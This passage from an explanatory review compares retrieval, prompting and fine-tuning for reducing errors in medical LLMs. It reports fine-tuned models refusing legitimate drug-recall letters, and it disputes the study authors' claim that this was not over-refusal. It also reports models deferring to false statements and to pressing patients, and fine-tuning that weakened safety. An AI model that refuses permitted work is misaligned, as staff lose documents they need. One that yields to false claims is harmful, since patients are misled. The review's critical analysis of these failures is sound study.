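A search that ranks passages by similarity always returns the most similar ones, even when none is relevant. Kim and colleagues asked 18 medical experts to check how often this happens. For each of 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam, the search returned 16 passages from research papers, textbooks, guidelines and other sources. Only 22% of the passages supported any essential part of the correct answer, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages did.

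The models did not reliably ignore the irrelevant passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant passages and 1.8 relevant ones per answer. The share of its answers without any factual error fell from 68% to 62%, a difference of about 12 answers. The drop is small, and the share of individual statements that were correct fell by only 1.6 points, but retrieval clearly did not produce the improvement that developers expect from it.

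Better searching helped with the harder questions. The researchers trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer as a new search query. Compared with no retrieval, these changes raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by up to 12 points on one set of exam questions and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6 points on another. They did not improve GPT-4o's score on MedQA, where it already answered 92% correctly without retrieval. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant passages better.

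A wrong passage can do more damage than an irrelevant one. In the MedQA experiment described earlier, GPT-4.1 lost most of its correct answers when it received misleading passages as user messages. Retrieval also adds passages to the prompt, and searching the open web makes misleading ones more likely. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overview, which bases its answers on web search results, tended to confirm clinical statements, including false ones about doses and contraindications.

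Passages can also be out of date. The collection in *Verifiable by Construction* includes a 2019 guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. Where the two overlap, a model could quote the older advice accurately and still be wrong. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches both a local collection, updated once a year, and about 200 approved websites. When the results disagree, the system gives priority to the live website result. This helps when a dose limit has recently been lowered, but the live result is not always more reliable.

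A system can also leave out facts that the documents contain. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, included only 78% of the facts in the reference answers. Yet in a sample of 50 questions across several models, 99.2% of the facts in the answers were faithful to the patient's record. A clinician who checks every statement against the record would therefore find almost no errors but could still miss an important omission.

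Looking up an exact code fails more safely than searching by similarity. If Liu and colleagues' software finds no insert for a drug, it sends the prescription to a pharmacist for manual review instead of using a similar drug's insert. Staff can correct an entry by editing one record, but they have to keep the inserts current, and the researchers didn't measure how long that takes. The 583 inserts cover only part of the hospital's drug list.

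Showing a source doesn't ensure that people notice a mistake. Each of the system's alerts included evidence from the package insert, yet the two junior pharmacists accepted five of its 15 false alarms. (They also worked much better with the system than without it, catching 98% of the inappropriate prescriptions instead of 55%.)

Prompting alone avoids some of these dangers because it has no document collection that can go out of date and no search that can return the wrong passage. It also needs less upkeep, although the hospital has to retest the prompt when the model changes. A retrieval system needs testing when either the model or the collection changes, and one named person should be responsible for removing documents that newer ones have replaced. The main weakness of prompting alone is that the clinician has no source to check when the model has learned something false.

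### Why percentage reductions cannot be ranked

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026), a systematic review of 44 studies, includes a table comparing how much different methods reduce hallucinations. It lists reductions of 30–50% for retrieval, 20–35% for methods in which a model checks its own work, 15–25% for specialised training, and 85–95% for human review.

Not all of these figures measure reductions. The review's text describes the 85–95% for human review as accuracy, and the 20–35% for self-checking as an improvement in factual accuracy. The table also lists a 20–40% reduction for red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to provoke errors, but the abstract describes this as better detection, which does not by itself remove errors. Basu and Huynh acknowledge that the studies used different definitions and measures, so they did not combine the results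 statistically. These differences also make the ranking unreliable.

Even genuine reductions are hard to compare, as these results from the report's own examples show.

| Change to the prompt | What counted as an error | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, average of six models | Elaborating on an invented detail | 66% | 44% | −33% |
| Warning, GPT-5 | Adopting or elaborating on an invented detail | 65% | 7.67% | −88% |
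| Package inserts, Qwen3-14B | A prescription review that contradicts the insert or guidance | 19.7% | 4.7% | −76% |
| Retrieved passages, GPT-4o | An answer with any factual error | 32% | 38% | +19% |

The warning to GPT-5 produced a larger relative improvement than the package inserts given to Qwen3-14B, but the two methods corrected different errors. The inserts supplied correct drug doses, which Qwen3-14B could not have gotten from a warning. GPT-5's error was to treat an imaginary laboratory test as real, and a package insert would not have corrected that. The two forms of retrieval in the table also had opposite effects, so a single figure for retrieval means little.

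Relative reductions also don't show how many errors a method prevents, since halving an error rate of 2% prevents only one error per hundred answers. Some papers also write percentage points as percentages. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe a rise in GPT-4's accuracy from 67.9% to 80.8% as an improvement of 12.9%. If they report hallucinations the same way, their average reduction of 15.1% is a fall of 15.1 percentage points. From a starting rate of 40%, that would be a relative reduction of 38%. Their definition of a hallucination also includes failing to follow the user's instructions, which many other researchers would not count.

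A hospital can rank the methods for its own purposes only through a paired comparison with a single definition of an error.

### Is the fact missing or unused?

Retrieval is needed when a model lacks a fact, such as a newly lowered dose limit. If the model has learned the fact but fails to apply it, as with the metformin rule, it needs a better instruction.

A developer can find out which problem is more common by examining 20 or 30 wrong answers:

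1. Ask the model for the necessary fact by itself, in several wordings and without the patient's details. If it answers correctly nearly every time, the fact was unused, so try an instruction that names the check.
2. If the model answers wrongly or inconsistently, paste the correct passage into the prompt and ask the original question again. If the answer is now right, the fact was missing and retrieval could help.
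3. If the answer is still wrong, the system needs both the passage and clearer instructions for applying it.

The second step shows what retrieval could achieve with a perfect search, so a real system will do somewhat worse. If pasting in the right passage corrects only two of the 30 answers, building and maintaining a document collection is probably not worth the effort. If it corrects 20 and the missing facts are all about drugs on the hospital's list, looking up each drug by its code is probably safer than searching by similarity.

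## Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

When a model has learned a fact but fails to use it, a developer can either add an instruction to the prompt or fine-tune the model on requests paired with good answers. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on the same mistake.

### One drug under two names

The researchers asked five models for a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. Such a letter might warn against Tylenol and recommend acetaminophen (paracetamol), which is the same drug. The models had matched brand and generic names almost perfectly in an earlier test, so a model that wrote the letter was failing to use information it had.

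The test covered 50 drugs, some with common names and some with rare ones. The researchers added two instructions to the request, first separately and then together. In substance they read:

> You may refuse this request if it rests on a mistake. Before you answer, recall how the brand name and the generic name are related.

The table shows how many of the 50 letters each model refused to write.

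| Model | Plain request | Both instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | at least 33 |

On its own, permission to refuse led GPT-4 to refuse 32 letters and GPT-4o to refuse 31, but it barely affected the Llama models. The recall cue helped GPT-4 and Llama3-8B most. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right reason in all 47 refusals. Llama3-8B refused 33 letters without explaining the mistake, so a user could still believe that the two names belonged to different drugs.

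Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the recall cue requires the prompt writer to know in advance which fact the user will get wrong. A cue about drug names, for example, would not help a user who confuses milligrams with micrograms. Permission to refuse doesn't require this knowledge, but with that permission alone, even the best models still wrote more than a third of the letters.

### Putting the refusal into the weights

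The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B, the two models that had responded least well to the prompt. They used 300 training examples, one for each combination of 50 drugs, two directions of substitution and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini). Each example paired the plain request with the answer one of those three models had written when given both instructions. In effect, this trained the two fine-tuned models to behave as though they had been given the instructions.

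To check that the models had not just memorized the 50 drugs in the training set, the researchers tried 100 requests about other drugs, all for cancer. The tuned GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 and gave the right reason for 79. The tuned Llama3-8B refused 99 and gave the right reason for 70. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini had refused 12 and Llama3-8B had refused 30. Results were similar for singers, writers and places with two names, so the models had learned something more general than a list of drugs. Their scores on ten benchmarks, including the US medical licensing exams, hardly changed.

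GPT-4o-mini refused 62% of the letters with a good prompt and 100% after fine-tuning, but those figures come from different sets of drugs. The cancer drugs, used to test fine-tuning, seem to have been easier, since the untuned Llama3-8B refused 30% of the letters in that set and 6% in the first. Fine-tuning clearly worked much better than the plain request, but its advantage over a good prompt is unclear because the researchers didn't run that prompt on the cancer drugs.

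### Refusing letters that the model should write

To check whether the tuned models refused too often, Chen and colleagues gave them 20 legitimate requests: ten based on real drug safety recalls by the US regulator, five on cancelled events and five on government announcements. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. The researchers nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning did not cause over-refusal, noting that the models always explained why they refused. Mass General Brigham's press release makes the same claim, citing the benchmark scores.

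That conclusion is hard to accept, because the tuned GPT-4o-mini refused 25% of the requests it should have fulfilled and the tuned Llama3-8B refused 40%. With only 20 requests, the true rates could lie anywhere from 9% to 49% and from 19% to 64%, respectively. The tuned models reportedly refused more often than the untuned ones, so at least some of these refusals came from the training. Explaining a refusal is better than not explaining it, but it still leaves the hospital without the document it needs. Benchmarks made up largely of exam questions can't rule out such refusals, because a model can answer every exam question and still refuse to draft a recall notice.

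The likely cause is the training set, which paired requests to switch people from one drug name to another with refusals and included no letter of this kind that the model should write. A model could fit these examples perfectly by learning to refuse any letter that tells people to switch. Some of these letters are legitimate, because a regulator may recall one manufacturer's contaminated tablets while another version of the same drug stays safe. Adding legitimate requests with good answers would probably help, and so would a bigger test. For comparison, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measures over-refusal on five benchmarks, one of which has 250 harmless prompts that look toxic.

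The break-even formula for abstention prompts, *c* / (*wg* + *c*), roughly estimates when fine-tuning is worthwhile. On the cancer drugs, fine-tuning prevented 88 false letters per 100 mistaken requests for GPT-4o-mini and 69 for Llama3-8B. If the untuned models would have fulfilled all 20 legitimate requests, fine-tuning lost 25 and 40 good letters per 100 legitimate requests, respectively. Under that assumption, if a false letter is as bad as a missing one, fine-tuning is worthwhile when more than 22% of requests rest on a mistake for GPT-4o-mini, or 37% for Llama3-8B. If a false letter is ten times as bad, the thresholds fall to about 3% and 5%.

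Prompting may also cause over-refusal. The researchers did not test the two instructions on the 20 legitimate requests, so the study does not show which method causes more of it. But the false alarms in *Cancer-Myth* show that a prompt can make a model dispute sound questions.

### Do newer models still comply?

All five models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, is the closest later test. It gave eight models 300 false statements written for the study, 19 of them about medicine, each both alone and inside a routine task such as writing part of a thesis. GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the statements when they stood alone but went along with 259 of those when they appeared inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, going along with 92 of 297.

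These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The tasks discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions when they left false statements uncorrected. Each statement also appeared in up to ten versions of the task, and the figures appear to count a failure on any of them. Even so, a model can evidently build on a statement that it can identify as false. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally give in to a user who keeps pressing.

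Chen, Lin and colleagues also added a fact-checking instruction to the system prompts of two small models. Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate rose from zero to 20.5% on 134 statements that it had failed to correct without the instruction. Some of that rise may be random variation, because the researchers chose the statements based on those failures. Llama 3.1 8B's rate on the same statements fell from 39.6% to 38.1%.

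A third method, steering, worked better. It shifts the model's internal activity as it runs, without changing the prompt or weights. Steering raised Qwen's correction rate to 58.2% but cut its accuracy on a general exam from 77.6% to 61.0%. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial service doesn't have.

### Does medical training make a model more factual?

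The drug-name training targeted one behaviour, whereas developers of medical models usually train on large amounts of medical text or exam questions, hoping to improve the model's knowledge in general. This often raises exam scores. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17% for MedGemma-4B and 20% for BioMed-R1-8B over their base models. But Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, had the highest average in the same comparison.

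The advantage can also disappear once the model has documents to read. In *MedMeta* (2026), models wrote the conclusions of reviews that pool several medical studies. LLM judges preferred MedGemma's conclusions to those of Gemma, its general-purpose counterpart, when both worked from memory. When both received source material, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. A hospital that already uses retrieval may therefore gain little from a medical model.

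Medical training can improve one ability and damage another. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, did worse than the general version on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. But *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) found that UltraMedical did better than the general version at comparing and combining numbers from clinical records. Most medical models in that study did worse than general ones, and the exceptions had been trained on written reasoning steps.

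In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical also became safer, but three other medical models became less safe, and medical training brought no significant benefit overall. The paper suggests that training a model to answer every clinical question may weaken refusals it learned earlier. Alkaeed and colleagues found that, among 16 open models, the medical ones were not consistently more stable under rewording.

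For medical images, *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) reports that general models hallucinated less than medical models of the same size on all five image types. One of its two comparisons pairs MedGemma with Qwen3-VL, a model from a different developer, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

The best evidence for medical training comes from testing whether models resist pressure from patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. When the diagnosis was plausible, Gemma 3 27B changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations, compared with 48.3% for the medically trained MedGemma 27B. When the patient named an invented disease, Gemma adopted it 50.0% of the time and MedGemma 26.2%. Medical training roughly halved that error,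 but choosing a different model helped more, since Claude Sonnet 5, a general model, never adopted an invented disease.

*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) found a similar but partly illusory advantage. Its simulated patients pressed an unsafe belief over five turns, such as the idea that a worrying symptom could wait. Gemma 3 4B agreed in 67.9% of its replies and MedGemma 4B in 46.2%, but the share of clearly safe replies was only slightly higher for MedGemma (20.2%) than for Gemma (16.4%). Most of the gap in agreement was due to ambiguous replies, which may not persuade a patient to see a doctor.

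### Training on a psychiatrist's idea of good reasoning

Training aimed at a particular behaviour looks more promising than general medical training. *TD-DPO* (2026), for instance, reports that training on pairs of better and worse replies made a model less likely to agree with users' mistakes in conversations about autism.

In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models that a hospital could run without sending psychiatric notes to an outside company. Five experts wrote a rubric for clinical accuracy, clarity and organization. A grading model learned to apply the rubric from 18,569 questions and answers based on psychiatric papers, then scored the Qwen3 models' answers to practice questions.

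For each practice question, the model writes several answers, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. If three answers score 1, 2 and 1, the average is 1.33, so the second answer gets +0.67 and the other two get −0.33. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the second more likely and answers like the others less likely.

After training, the four-billion-parameter model's score on 1,737 difficult questions rose from 24.8% to 30.4%, and the eight-billion-parameter model's rose from 28.3% to 32.4%. Senior medical students scored 30.9%. Whether a model answered a question correctly before training was almost uncorrelated with whether it did so afterwards. This implies that the larger model corrected about 400 wrong answers but got about 330 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The test set also slightly favoured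 the trained version, because it contained questions that at least five of 13 models had failed, and the untrained version was one of the 13. On medical questions outside psychiatry, the larger model gained less than one percentage point.

Three clinicians then compared the larger model's reasoning before and after training on 521 questions, without knowing which was which. Clinical errors decreased in 48.9% of cases and increased in about 22%, and the reasoning became clearer in 63.9%. When training had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the clinicians found more clinical errors but still rated the new reasoning as clearer and better organized on average. This could make the errors harder to spot.

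The grading model may have contributed to this. When it and the clinicians each preferred one of two answers, they always agreed on which was clearer, but agreed on which was more clinically accurate only 71.7% of the time. The training did improve the reasoning overall, but Lin and colleagues did not try giving the untrained model the rubric in a prompt, so their results don't show whether changing the weights was necessary.

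### Prompts and weight changes as safety measures

The two methods also differ in how a hospital can control them after deployment.

| | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Works only if the software sends it | Present in every conversation |
| Reversal | Delete the line | Restore the old weights |
| Inspection | Clinicians can read it | Clinicians can read the examples but not the weights |
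| Main cost | Extra tokens in every request | Preparing examples, training, sometimes a higher price |
| Side effects | End when the line is deleted | Last until someone restores or retrains the weights |
| Change of vendor | Copy the text and retest | Often impossible to move the tuned model |
| New base model | Retest | Retrain and retest |

**Persistence.** A prompt can lose its influence even while it remains in the conversation. When Joy and Farhan told models not to give in to the patient, unsafe agreement fell from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies, and the first unsafe reply came about 0.8 turns later on average. But 77.8% of conversations still contained at least one unsafe reply. Fine-tuning removes the risk that a developer forgets to include the instruction, though nobody seems to have tested the fine-tuned drug-name models over several turns.

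**Inspection and side effects.** It is harder to predict a model's behaviour from its training examples than from a written instruction. No training example in the drug-name study called for refusing a genuine recall notice, yet the tuned models refused some legitimate requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found broader side effects. In some, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety, and in others, training on one narrow task caused harmful behaviour outside that task. A prompt can also have unwanted effects, but a paired comparison can trace them to a particular line.

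**Cost.** In the drug-name study, Chen and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Llama3-8B takes under an hour on rented hardware and costs less than $10. The tuned GPT-4o-mini cost 1.5 times as much per token as the untuned version. On a 1,000-token request, that surcharge equals the price of 500 more tokens, while the two prompt instructions add only a few dozen. At that rate, fine-tuning saves money only if it replaces a very long prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) cites avoiding a long system prompt as its reason for fine-tuning, but its training set had 7,019 examples, which would take a clinician 117 hours to check at one minute each.

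**Vendors and new models.** A hospital that fine-tunes a commercial model through the vendor's service usually can't move the tuned model elsewhere. With an open model it can keep the weights, but it may then be slow to adopt a better one, as the strong scores of the untuned Qwen3-8B suggest. ICCN's *three frontier models were asked*, a commentary for critical care staff, advises hospitals to decide in advance who will rerun their tests when a vendor updates a model without telling them. The advice applies to both methods, but a failed test is much quicker to fix by editing a line of the prompt than by fine-tuning again.

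The choice of method can change which model is best. *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering* compares models that extract information from biomedical papers. GPT-4o was the most accurate after fine-tuning, but Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better than GPT-4o when each question had a tailored prompt. A hospital should therefore compare combinations of model and method rather than choose the model first.

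A developer who wants to fine-tune should still write a good prompt first. The developer can use it to generate the training answers, as in the drug-name study, and the tuned model has to beat the prompted model's score on the same cases. Clinicians should check the generated answers before training starts. The training set should include plenty of legitimate requests that closely resemble the mistaken ones, and the test set should include several hundred more.
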